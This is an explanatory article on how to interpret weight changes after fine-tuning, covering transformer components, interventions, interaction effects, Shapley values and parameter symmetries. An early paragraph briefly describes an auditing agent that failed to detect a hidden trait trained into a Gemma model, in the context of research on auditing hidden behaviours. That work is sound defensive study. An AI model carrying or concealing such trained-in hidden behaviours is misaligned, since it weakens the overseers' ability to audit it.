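# Interpreting parameter changes in a fine-tuned network: why one component's change can mislead about what the network learned

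## What changes when a network is fine-tuned, and how is the change measured?

Fine-tuning trains a neural network further, on a smaller and more specific set of examples, after it has already learned from a large, general body of data. This training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what it computes. Fine-tuning can turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions, or a general image model into a classifier of satellite photographs. It usually changes weights throughout the network at the same time, and the procedure does not record the purpose of each change.

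To find out what training did, researchers compare the network before and after. This is called model diffing, after the "diff" that shows programmers only the changed lines of a program. The phrase is older, but Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) popularized it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Some methods, such as one in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, analyze the changes to all the weights at once. Many studies instead examine one component, which can be any part of the network, from an entire layer down to one neuron or one weight matrix.

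Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* lists practical reasons for comparing models, including to see how two candidate releases differ and to find the full effect of a training set, including side effects. The team built an AI agent that questions two models and looks for systematic differences. For example, it found that two versions of Gemini differ in when they add a suicide helpline to a refusal. Other researchers had trained a small Gemma model to assume that the user is female. The agent missed this trait but reported side effects of the training, such as shorter and plainer answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that two other methods also missed the trait. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the test model, which training had changed in several more noticeable ways.

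Even a complete list of behavioural differences would not show which weights are responsible for them, and a developer needs to know this to remove an unwanted behaviour by editing weights. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, give this as a reason for studying single components. They also warn that a capability may persist after a developer removes the updates that seemed responsible for it.

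### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models and many image models. A transformer for text splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Its value at any depth is the sum of the original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. A component in the twentieth layer therefore receives input that includes the accumulated output of the previous nineteen layers, and a change in any of them can change that input.

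Each layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"). The attention block contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between token positions. A head has four matrices: query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O). If xᵢ is the residual stream at position i, written as a row, then in the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the head computes

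score(i, j) = xᵢ Q Kᵀ xⱼᵀ / √d

output(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ V O

where d is the head's internal width. A function called softmax turns the scores for position i into the attention weights aᵢⱼ, which are positive and sum to 1. In a language model, j runs only over position i and those before it.

The query and key matrices enter this calculation only through their product, the query-key product (QK), which determines where the head attends for a given input. The value and output matrices likewise enter only through the value-output product (VO), which determines what the head writes given what it reads. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, so fine-tuning can change one without changing the other.

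An MLP block consists of neurons, usually several times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron has a reading direction, an activation function and a writing direction. The network computes how far the stream points along the reading direction, applies the activation function, and adds the writing direction to the stream, scaled by the result. One can think of the reading direction as a pattern detector and the writing direction as the response to that pattern.

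Layer normalisation puts the stream on a standard scale before each block. The classic version subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. After the last layer, an output projection (the unembedding) converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

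Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are also a sum, apart from the final normalisation, and each head and each neuron contributes a term. That term is only the component's direct effect. The components are not separate contributors, because each one's output also feeds later components, whose terms depend on it.

### Kinds of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good responses to prompts. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "reinforcement learning" (RL) to mean training in which the model generates its own responses and the ones that earn a high reward are made more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference copy of the model, and needs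 no separate reward model.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts how the weights can change, and developers can combine it with any of these objectives. It leaves the original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin trained matrices, B and A, so the network computes with W + (α/r)BA. The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α is a scaling constant. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026), for instance, used ranks from 8 to 32. For a square matrix with 1,024 rows, rank 8 means training 16,384 numbers instead of about a million.

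SFT and RL change a network's parameters by very different amounts. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared checkpoints from before and after each stage of training and found that RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, measured the average size of the updates and found that SFT's were one to two orders of magnitude larger than RL's. Yet the RL models made substantial gains in reasoning. A small change under one method therefore does not show that the model learned less than it would have under another.

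### The delta and its size

The basic object of study is the fine-tuning delta: the fine-tuned weights minus the weights the network had before fine-tuning. For a single matrix,

ΔW = W′ − W

with W the matrix before and W′ the matrix after. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) points out that the delta is the accumulated sum of all the small updates made during training. It records only the net result, so a weight that moved away and came back has a delta of zero.

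To compare matrices of different scale, researchers divide the size of the delta by the size of the original. Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse or Relearn?*, write this relative weight change as

ρ = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

where the bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries. A matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has norm 5. If training changes the 3 to 3.05 and leaves the rest alone, the delta has norm 0.05 and ρ is 0.01, or one per cent.

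Measured changes vary widely. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned the last six blocks of CLIP, a model that links images with text, to recognise patterns in synthetic financial charts. Accuracy rose from 13.6% to 98.5%, while the value-output products of the heads in those blocks changed by about 1% on average. Turkoglu and colleagues report a ρ of 0.055 in the attention layers of Aurora, a weather model, after fine-tuning at its original resolution, and 0.218 after adaptation to a finer one. In the attention layers of CROMA, a satellite-image model, ρ reached 1.33 on one crop-mapping task, so the delta was larger than the original matrices.

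The change can be just as uneven within a single network. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) applied the formula layer by layer to a model of orbital trajectories and found values below 0.02 in the early layers and above 0.10 in the deep ones. The paper places the model's knowledge of physics in the deep layers, and takes these values as support for the view that fine-tuning had overwritten it. But ρ measures the size of a change, so it cannot show on its own that the knowledge was overwritten.

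One reason is that ρ doesn't measure direction. Turkoglu and colleagues also measured how well a matrix keeps its dominant directions, those along which it transforms its input most strongly. Fine-tuning disrupted these directions far more than random updates of the same norm did, so two deltas of equal size can affect a matrix very differently. Size also doesn't determine how an update affects behaviour. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) examined LoRA-style adapters trained repeatedly on the same solutions. The norm of their trained factors varied by a few per cent between adapters, while the number of points the adapters lost in a later stress test varied fivefold.

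### Movement, behaviour and contribution

The claim that fine-tuning "changed" a head can refer to how far the head's weights moved, how differently the head now behaves, or how much the update to the head contributes to the network's new behaviour.

The delta measures only how far the parameters moved. To measure how a component's behaviour changed, a researcher has to run both networks on the same inputs and compare the component's activity. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) did this for attention heads in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. At each position, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between a head's attention weights before and after fine-tuning. They then averaged over positions and test examples to get one number per head.

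A head's behaviour can change even when its parameters do not. Suppose a developer freezes a head during fine-tuning and trains everything else. The head's delta is zero, but the layers before it now write something different into the residual stream, so the head may attend to different tokens and pass on different information.

Contribution is the hardest of the three to establish, partly because it resembles the component's overall importance. *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) compared several checkpoints of a model for relational data and found that the weight changes in each were spread almost evenly over the heads. When the researchers removed eight heads of one checkpoint one at a time, however, one head stood out because removing it raised the model's error measure by about 0.032. The paper concludes that weight changes can suggest which components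 to study, but only an intervention can establish what they do. The experiment shows that the head matters in the trained network, but not how much of its importance is due to the latest training, since the head may already have been indispensable before then.

### Four ways to intervene

Researchers who want evidence about cause and effect change something in the network and watch the output. Four interventions recur in work on fine-tuning.

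| Intervention | What the researcher changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removes a component's output, or replaces it with an uninformative value such as zero or an average | All weights |
| Activation patching | Replaces a component's activity with its activity from another run or another model | All weights of the network that receives the patch |
| Reversion | Restores one component of the fine-tuned network to its earlier weights | The updates to all other components |
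| Retention (in some papers, grafting) | Keeps the updates of one component and restores all the rest | The earlier weights of all other components |

Ablation and activation patching intervene on a network's activity. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) concentrates on patches taken from a run of the same model on a different input. To study fine-tuning, a researcher can instead run the original network on the same input and insert one head's activity into the fine-tuned network. This undoes the whole change in the head's behaviour, including any part that came from changes in earlier layers. Ferrando and colleagues caution that replacing a component's activity with zeros or random noise can push a network outside its normal range of activity, which undermines conclusions about the component.

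Reversion and retention act on weights, so they test the component's own update. Liao and colleagues score reversion by how much performance the fine-tuned network loses when that update is undone. They score retention by the share of the total improvement that the update recovers when the rest of the network is restored to its original weights. The two scores can differ because the rest of the network is fine-tuned in the first test and original in the second.

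### Joint adaptation and self-repair

In all four interventions, the components after the altered one still run on the input they now receive, so they can compensate for part of the alteration. This compensation has two separate causes.

Joint adaptation is compensation that arises during training. Each training step adjusts every weight based on the network's current errors, which depend on the current state of all the components. If one layer has already corrected an error, training does little to make the other layers correct it. If an early layer begins to write something new into the residual stream, the later layers adjust to it, sometimes by counteracting it. These adjustments stay in the weights, so each component's delta partly reflects what the other components were doing during training.

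When a researcher removes a component, later components receive a different input, and some respond in a way that restores part of the missing effect. This self-repair happens within a single run, without training or weight changes, and can also occur in a network that has never been fine-tuned. Ferrando and colleagues list it among the limits of causal interventions because it makes any one component's role hard to judge.

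Suppose a researcher reverts the update to one attention head and the fine-tuned model performs as well as before. The update may have done nothing. Alternatively, other components may have learned the same thing during training, later components may compensate for the missing update when the model runs, or both. The unchanged score is consistent with all of these explanations.

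## Why can one component's change not be read alone?

A network with three weights is small enough to work out in full, and it can already mislead someone who looks at only one of them. Let the weight a scale the input x, and let two later weights, b and c, turn the result into two outputs:

y₁ = abx

y₂ = acx

Here a stands for an early component from which two later components both receive input. With x = 1 and starting values a = 2, b = 1 and c = 1, both outputs equal 2. Fine-tuning then trains the network towards y₁ = 2.5 and y₂ = 0.

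### Training the three weights

Take half the sum of the squared errors as the loss:

L = ½(ab − 2.5)² + ½(ac)²

Let training follow gradient flow, the idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each weight then moves at a rate equal to minus the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight:

da/dt = b(2.5 − ab) − c(ac)

db/dt = a(2.5 − ab)

dc/dt = −a(ac)

If we multiply the first line by a, the second by b and the third by c, the right-hand side of the first line equals the sum of the other two. So a² changes exactly as fast as b² + c², and a² − b² − c² stays constant throughout training. This happens because a can be rescaled against b and c without changing either output.

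The quantity a² − b² − c² starts at 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. Training ends when both errors are zero, so ab = 2.5 and ac = 0. Since a² can't fall below 2, ac = 0 means c = 0. Putting b = 2.5/a into a² − b² = 2 gives a² = 1 + √7.25, so a = 1.922 and b = 1.301.

The first output, y₁, rose by 25%, although the weight upstream of it, a, fell by about 4%. Someone who looked only at a would conclude that fine-tuning had weakened the path to y₁.

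Now suppose training targets only y₁. The weight c then gets no gradient and stays at 1. The same algebra, with a² − b² fixed at 3, gives a = 2.101.

| | a | b | c | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| After training both outputs | 1.922 | 1.301 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| After training y₁ only | 2.101 | 1.190 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.101 |

y₁ increases by the same amount in both runs, but a falls in one and rises in the other. The direction of a's change depends on what training required of y₂, an output that someone studying y₁ might never have measured.

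### What a gradient contains

This dependence comes from the equation for da/dt, which contains b and c as well as a and has one term for each output. At the start, the error in y₁ pushes a up at a rate of 0.5 and the error in y₂ pushes it down at a rate of 2, so a falls. As c shrinks, the second term fades and the remaining error in y₁ pushes a back up. The weight drops to about 1.889 and then rises to 1.922, so its delta of −0.078 is the net result of a fall and a smaller rise.

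Real networks follow the same rule on a larger scale. For one example and one token position, the gradient of a weight matrix W is the product of two vectors,

∂L/∂W = δhᵀ

where h is the activity that enters the matrix and δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to what leaves it. Every earlier layer affects h. Every later layer affects δ, because the derivative travels back through all of them. Training then adds up these products over all the examples and all the behaviours they call for. The same data can therefore move a matrix differently depending on the weights around it, and the resulting delta reflects every error the network had to reduce.

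### Dividing the gain between two updates

Even a researcher who knows all three deltas can't divide the gain of 0.5 in y₁ among them by reverting one update at a time. Only the updates to a and b affect y₁. Reverting a to its old value of 2 gives y₁ = 2.602, which suggests that a's update lowered y₁ by 0.102. Reverting b to 1 gives y₁ = 1.922, which suggests that b's update raised y₁ by 0.578. Together these effects add up to 0.476, which is less than the actual gain of 0.5.

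Retention gives different numbers. With only a's update in place, y₁ falls by 0.078, from 2 to 1.922. With only b's, it rises by 0.602, to 2.602. These changes add up to 0.524, which is more than the change with both updates in place.

The exact decomposition, with a and b at their starting values, explains both discrepancies:

Δy₁ = a·Δb + b·Δa + Δa·Δb = 0.602 − 0.078 − 0.024 = 0.500

The first two terms are the effects of each update on its own. The third is their interaction, which exists only because both weights changed. It doesn't belong to either update alone, so if we apply the updates one at a time, it is counted as part of the effect of whichever comes second.

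| Order of the updates | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|
| a first, then b | −0.078 | 0.578 |
| b first, then a | −0.102 | 0.602 |
| Average of the two orders | −0.090 | 0.590 |

Retention measures the effect of applying a component's update before all the others, and reversion measures the effect of applying it after them. For any component in a network of any size, the two scores differ by exactly the interaction between that component's update and all the others together. A disagreement between the scores is therefore informative and doesn't mean that either is wrong.

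The second output is a starker case. Applying a's update first lowers y₂ by 0.078, but applying it last has no effect because c is already zero. The error in y₂ drove a down during training, yet reverting a in the trained network doesn't change y₂, so reverting it doesn't show why a moved.

Interactions also depend on the scale of measurement. On a logarithmic scale, a and b don't interact in the output y₁, because log y₁ = log a + log b. The 25% rise in y₁ is the product of a factor of 0.961 from a and a factor of 1.301 from b. Two researchers can therefore disagree about how strongly the same network's components interact if one scores it in logits and the other in probabilities.

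### Averaging over the orders

The last row of the table is the Shapley value, a method of sharing out credit that Lloyd Shapley developed in 1953 for cooperative games. It applies the updates in every possible order, records how much each one adds when its turn comes, and averages. If v(S) is the effect of applying the updates in a set S, and there are n updates in all, the credit of update i is

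φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

with the sum running over every set S that leaves out i. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

*Explaining the "Why"* (2026) uses the value to explain changes in arbitrary measures, and lists four properties that no other method satisfies together: the credits add up to the total, an update that never adds anything gets zero, two updates that always add the same amount get equal credit, and the credits for a sum of two measures are the sums of the credits. The method is common wherever several parts of a calculation change together. For example, *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) applies it to a credit-loss forecast built from three component models, so that the explanation of an error doesn't depend on which component the analyst replaces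 first.

Averaging settles the bookkeeping: the credits add up and no order gets special treatment. A formula that Bouchaffra (2026) uses in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* makes clear what happens to the interactions:

φᵢ = Σ Δ(B) / |B|

Here B runs over every group that contains i, and Δ(B) is the part of the joint effect that appears only when all members of B are present. Each Δ(B) is split equally among the members of B. In the three-weight network, a and b each receive half of −0.024, which changes −0.078 to −0.090 and 0.602 to 0.590. The equal split is a convention and isn't derived from the network.

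Shapley values can also hide differences that matter in practice. If two updates produce no gain separately but a gain of 1 together, each gets a credit of ½. Each also gets ½ if either update alone produces the full gain of 1 and the two together still produce only 1. A developer who reverts one update loses the whole gain in the first case and nothing in the second.

Even after averaging, a component's credit for a behaviour can depend on what the training targets. When training targets y₁ alone, the Shapley value of a's update is +0.111 instead of −0.090, although the gain is the same.

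An exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because it needs the effect of every subset of updates, and the number of subsets doubles with each added component. Bouchaffra notes that the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 already have 4,096 subsets, and keeps only single heads and pairs. (The interactions in that analysis measure how much the heads' attention patterns overlap on 500 examples, not effects on the model's output.) In *All for 1-Bit*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate Shapley values for whole transformer layers by sampling, to decide how much capacity each layer should keep when they compress a model to one bit per weight. They argue that layer-by-layer estimates are unreliable because compression errors spread and interact.

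### Following the loss during training

Applying whole updates one after another is artificial in any order, since training moves all the weights together in small steps. One can instead follow the path that training took. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) did this in *LCA*, short for Loss Change Allocation. At each step they multiplied each parameter's movement by the slope of the loss in that parameter's direction:

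L(after) − L(before) ≈ Σᵢ (∂L/∂θᵢ) · Δθᵢ

Each term is one parameter's share of the change in loss at that step, negative if the parameter's movement lowered the loss and positive if it raised it. Interactions between parameters become negligible when the steps are small enough, because they are products of two small movements. All the shares added up over training then account for the whole change in loss.

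Training steps were far too large for the simple formula, which overestimated the total fall in loss by between 75% and more than 4,000%, depending on the network. Lan and colleagues instead averaged the slopes at the beginning, middle and end of each step, with weights of 1, 4 and 1, and subdivided the step where that was still too coarse. This brought the error over a whole run below 1%. The method also has to compute the slopes over the entire training set, which makes it much slower than training.

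Lan and colleagues applied the method to small image classifiers trained from scratch on handwritten digits and on the CIFAR-10 photographs. On average, only 50% to 58% of the parameters helped reduce the loss at any given step. The helpful parameters also changed from step to step, since a typical weight alternated, hurting almost as often as it helped. This can't happen in the three-weight network, because gradient flow always moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. They name noisy batches of examples, momentum and overly large steps as possible causes in real training.

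Whole layers can also increase the loss. In a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent, the first and last layers did so over training, consistently across ten runs, while all the other layers reduced it. When the researchers froze the first layer at its random starting values, the other layers, especially its neighbours, reduced the loss less, and the network performed no better. Freezing the last layer also made its neighbours reduce the loss less, but the network did improve.

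The researchers suspected that the last layer was responding too late to changes in the others. Momentum makes each update depend on older gradients, so they reduced it for the last layer only. That layer then began to help the network learn. As its gradients became more up to date, its neighbours contributed less, until some of them hurt learning. A layer's share of the learning therefore depended on how the other layers were trained. In two simpler networks trained on digits, however, every layer helped.

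Researchers have since extended the idea to language models. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits the change in loss on individual examples along chosen directions in weight space. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) divides that change exactly among training examples and parameters, then groups the parameters by layer. Its formula also shows that a layer can change without affecting the prediction on a given example if the update is at right angles to that example's gradient.

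All these methods attribute change along the path that training took. In the three-weight network, this attributes about −0.08 of the gain in y₁ to a and about 0.58 to b, which together account for the full gain, but a different path to the same final weights would give different shares. The result also depends on which quantity is measured. Loss Change Allocation would count a as helping at every moment of training, because a's movement always lowered the total loss, even though its net effect on y₁ was negative.

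### Interactions measured in real models

The three-weight network multiplies its weights, so some interaction is inevitable. The size of interactions in real models has to be measured, and most of the measurements date from 2026.

The closest match to the calculation above comes from knowledge editing, which changes individual facts stored in a model. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 edits to the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with MEMIT, a method that changes one MLP matrix in each of five layers. The edited model became worse at deciding between its own remembered answer and a conflicting document, even for facts that had not been edited. The strength of its preference normally varies widely from fact to fact, but after the edits this spread shrank to 0.62 of its original value.

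Anand had saved the five layers' weight changes and put them back into the original model in different combinations. Any one change alone left the spread between 0.97 and 1.03, which is practically no effect. The separate effects added up to a reduction of about 0.03, while all five changes together reduced the spread by 0.38. Leaving out any one layer's change brought the spread back up to between 0.79 and 0.85, undoing roughly half of the reduction. Retention scores would therefore be near zero for every layer, while the five reversion scores would add up to more than twice the whole effect. The Shapley values would average 0.076 per layer, which no single-layer experiment would reproduce.

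The result comes from one model and 174 test facts. MEMIT also calculates its updates with a formula instead of gradient descent, so the experiment shows how weight changes can combine, but not how they combine in ordinary fine-tuning.

*Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) measures how changes to early and late layers interact in fine-tuned models. The experiment divides a network at a fixed depth and combines the early layers of either the base model or its fine-tuned descendant with the late layers of either one, giving four combinations. For each combination, Zhou took the first position where the base and fine-tuned models disagree on the next token, and subtracted the logit of the base model's token from the logit of the fine-tuned model's token. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, replacing the base late layers with the fine-tuned ones raised this margin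 by an average of 0.759 logits when the early layers came from the base model, and by 2.439 when they came from the fine-tuned model. The difference, 1.680, is the interaction. More than two thirds of the late layers' effect on the margin in the fine-tuned model therefore depended on the changes to the early layers.

The interaction varied widely with the training, from −0.54 to +2.20 logits across seven published descendants of Llama-3.1-8B. Those models differ in many ways, so Zhou also ran a controlled comparison. Two LoRA fine-tunes learned identical responses, but one received ordinary instructions about the output format and the other received invented codes. The codes increased the interaction by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and by 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, although the updates in the two versions were nearly the same size. All six pairs of training runs showed an increase, but it ranged from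 2.1 to 9.5 logits, so with only three runs per model, the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

Measuring at tokens where two models disagree also tends to favour finding a large interaction. In the comparison of published pairs, the interaction was only 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements.

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that training only one or two layers of Llama-3.1-8B to reduce the model's toxicity barely changed it, while training groups of three or more often reduced it considerably. According to the paper, this result and the large differences between groups of equal size suggest that layers interact. The evidence is weaker than Anand's because each group was trained separately and larger groups have more parameters to train.

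In the most thorough test, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026, *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*) evaluated about 53,000 shortened versions of four language models, with and without a repair step, removing every combination of layer groups up to a set number. They compared the rise in loss from removing groups together with the sum of the rises from removing each group alone. Without repair, the two differed on average by 7% to 50% of the joint rise, depending on the model and the number of groups removed. Removing two nearby groups generally raised the loss by more than the sum, but this excess shrank with distance and was close to zero for layers more than about ten apart.

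A few groups, mostly at the beginning of the network, did the opposite. Removing any one of them more than doubled perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error. Removing two did much less damage than the sum of removing each alone, because a model that has already failed can't get much worse. The loss figures come from 16 short text sequences, and deleting a layer is a far larger change than fine-tuning it.

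Other experiments also found joint effects smaller than the sum of the separate effects. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) altered nine consecutive layers of a Llama model. Editing the layers one at a time lowered its score by 4.9 to 21.2 points each, 99.5 in total, but editing them all together lowered it by 34.3. The paper points out that later layers can compensate for a single edit, but that would make the joint drop larger than the sum, not smaller. The joint drop may be smaller partly because a score can't fall below zero. *Accordion* (2026) studied a model that runs some layers twice. Removing the second pass of three neighbouring layers one at a time raised the loss by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat (the natural unit of log loss) per token, but removing all three together raised it by 8.07.

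A discrepancy between separate and joint effects can therefore go either way, and no simple rule predicts which. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derives an exact formula for two layers. If H(s, t) is the output when a fraction s of the first layer's ablation and a fraction t of the second's are in place, then

H(1,1) − H(1,0) − H(0,1) + H(0,0) = ∫∫ ∂²H/∂s∂t ds dt

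with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The left side compares the same four cases as Zhou's experiment. The right side is zero when changing one layer has no influence on how the output responds to the other. Khemais argues that its sign depends on how the first change travels through all the layers in between, and could find no simpler quantity that predicts it. Tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct used five prompts, only three of which allowed the measurement. The interactions were 7%, 12% and 33% of the separate effects, which is enough to show that they exist in a real model but too little to say what is typical.

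Activation patching has the same problem. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, examined GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts that test whether a model can name the person who receives something. They measured each attention head's effect in two ways. The first method inserted the head's activity from the original prompt into a run on the altered prompt. The second inserted its activity from the altered prompt into a run on the original. These methods correspond to retention and reversion, but they swap activity instead of weights. For one important head, the first method gave an effect of 2.575 logits and the second gave 0.294. The second minus the first, −2.281, is the interaction between that head and the rest of the network.

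### When separate readings are safe

A component's change can be read separately when its interactions are small compared with its own effect, which has to be checked for each component. In the three-weight network, the interaction of −0.024 is only 5% of the total gain, and b's credit stays between 0.578 and 0.602 whatever order the changes are made in. But the same interaction is about 30% of a's separate effect.

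Small updates help, because the interaction between two updates is roughly their product multiplied by the mixed second derivative of the output. Halving both updates halves their separate effects and quarters the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a similar limit for patching:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (maximum curvature)

δ_M is the change in the component's output, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and the curvature measures how far the later layers depart from a linear function. The interaction disappears if either change is zero or if the later layers respond linearly. The experiments fit this. When the two prompts differed by a single word, the two ways of measuring heads ranked them almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in some models.

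For fine-tuning, the corresponding condition is that the network stays close enough to its original weights for a linear approximation to describe the change. This approximation has a separate term for each parameter and no products of updates. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. Small updates alone do not guarantee that the approximation is accurate, since Zhou's two LoRA versions had nearly equal update sizes but very different interactions.

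It is better to measure whether the updates to two parts of a network interact, which takes four cases: neither update, each one alone, and both. In Zhou's comparison, the late layers of OpenMath2, a descendant of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, raised the margin on mathematical prompts by 3.430 logits after the base model's early layers and by 3.275 after OpenMath2's own. The interaction of −0.154 was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a researcher can describe what those late layers contribute on such prompts without first describing the early ones. A study that has already swapped the late layers within the fine-tuned model can check this by also running the fine-tuned late layers after the base model's early layers, which Zhou says takes one forward pass.

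With many components, a practical check is to compare each component's retention and reversion scores. If they agree, the component has no net interaction with the rest, although large interactions can still cancel each other out. In one of the small transformers that Khemais tested, the interaction terms within layers had a median of 3.85 logits, but the median total was only 0.11 because the terms between layers largely offset them. Someone who plans to revert several components together should therefore test that combination directly.

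The check's result also holds only for the inputs tested. Zhou trained a version of Llama further on biomedical text and found an interaction of 0.018 logits on general prompts and 0.283 on biomedical ones. OpenMath2's interaction also varied, with a larger magnitude on a broad mixture of prompts (−0.535) than on mathematics (−0.154).

Even when the interaction is negligible, we can tell only what an update does, not why training made it. In both runs of the three-weight network, the interaction was at most 5% of the gain in y₁, yet the weight a decreased in one run and increased in the other.

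## Can weights change without changing what the network computes?

In the three-weight network, doubling a and halving both b and c changes every weight by at least half but leaves both outputs the same for every input. This is a function-preserving change. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the many forms such changes can take. One of the simplest is swapping two neurons of an MLP block, along with their reading and writing directions. Other forms occur inside attention heads and LoRA updates, where researchers often measure change one matrix at a time.

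### Trading scale between two matrices

If we multiply a head's query matrix Q by a positive number c and its key matrix K by 1/c, the two factors cancel in the attention scores:

(xᵢ cQ)(xⱼ K/c)ᵀ = xᵢ Q Kᵀ xⱼᵀ

Every attention score stays the same. Similarly, multiplying the value matrix by c and dividing the output matrix by c leaves the head's output unchanged, because (cV)(O/c) = VO. If the head adds constants (biases) to its queries, keys or values, these have to be scaled along with their matrices.

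The table compares two possible changes to a head with diagonal 2×2 matrices, using relative weight change as the measure.

| | Diagonal of V | Diagonal of O | Diagonal of VO | Change in V | Change in O | Change in VO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | | | |
| V times 4, O divided by 4 | 8, 4 | 0.25, 0.5 | 2, 2 | 300% | 75% | 0% |
| Both times 1.1 | 2.2, 1.1 | 1.1, 2.2 | 2.42, 2.42 | 10% | 10% | 21% |

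The first change has no effect on the head's output, while the second makes that output 21% stronger. But the first change looks much larger if you measure V and O separately.

Scaling is the simplest case. For any invertible matrix G, replacing V with VG and O with G⁻¹O leaves VO unchanged. G can rotate the head's internal coordinates, stretch some of them or mix them together. In a head of width 64, G has 4,096 entries that can vary independently. The value vectors inside the head change with G, so comparing them before and after fine-tuning can mislead in the same way as comparing the matrices.

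The same freedom exists in LoRA, whose update depends on the product BA. Suppose B is the 2×2 identity matrix and A is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The first rank (the first column of B times the first row of A) then contributes a matrix of norm 2, and the second rank contributes one of norm 1. Now let G have the rows (1, 10) and (0, 1). Replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves their product unchanged. BG equals G, and G⁻¹A has the rows (2, −10) and (0, 1), so the two ranks now contribute matrices of norm 10.2 and 10.0, which largely cancel.

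Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that, in any LoRA update of rank two or more, a suitable G can make the contribution of a chosen rank arbitrarily large. A claim such as "rank 3 of this adapter carries the new skill" therefore depends on how the factors are written, unless the researcher fixes a basis first.

MLP weights have less freedom to change without affecting the output. With the ReLU activation function, which passes positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, a neuron's reading direction can grow by a factor of c while its writing direction shrinks by the same factor, and the output stays the same. SwiGLU, a design common in current language models, multiplies two readings of the stream in each neuron and passes only one of them through a curved function. The direction for the other reading can be rescaled against the writing direction in the same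 way. With GELU, the smooth function in GPT-2, doubling the input doesn't exactly double the output, so this rescaling changes what the network computes.

### What rotary encoding and shared keys restrict

Many language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. The score then contains an extra matrix between Q and K:

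score(i, j) = xᵢ Q R Kᵀ xⱼᵀ / √d

R is a rotation that depends on the distance between positions i and j. A change of basis G now preserves the scores only if GRG⁻¹ = R at every distance. Plain scaling meets this condition, but a G that mixes coordinates rotating at different speeds does not. The value and output matrices still allow any invertible change of basis, because the rotation acts only on queries and keys.

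Rotary encoding also makes the query-key product a less complete description of a head. Two heads with the same QKᵀ can attend differently because the product leaves out the rotation, R. To compare such heads, a researcher needs to compute QRKᵀ at a range of distances between tokens.

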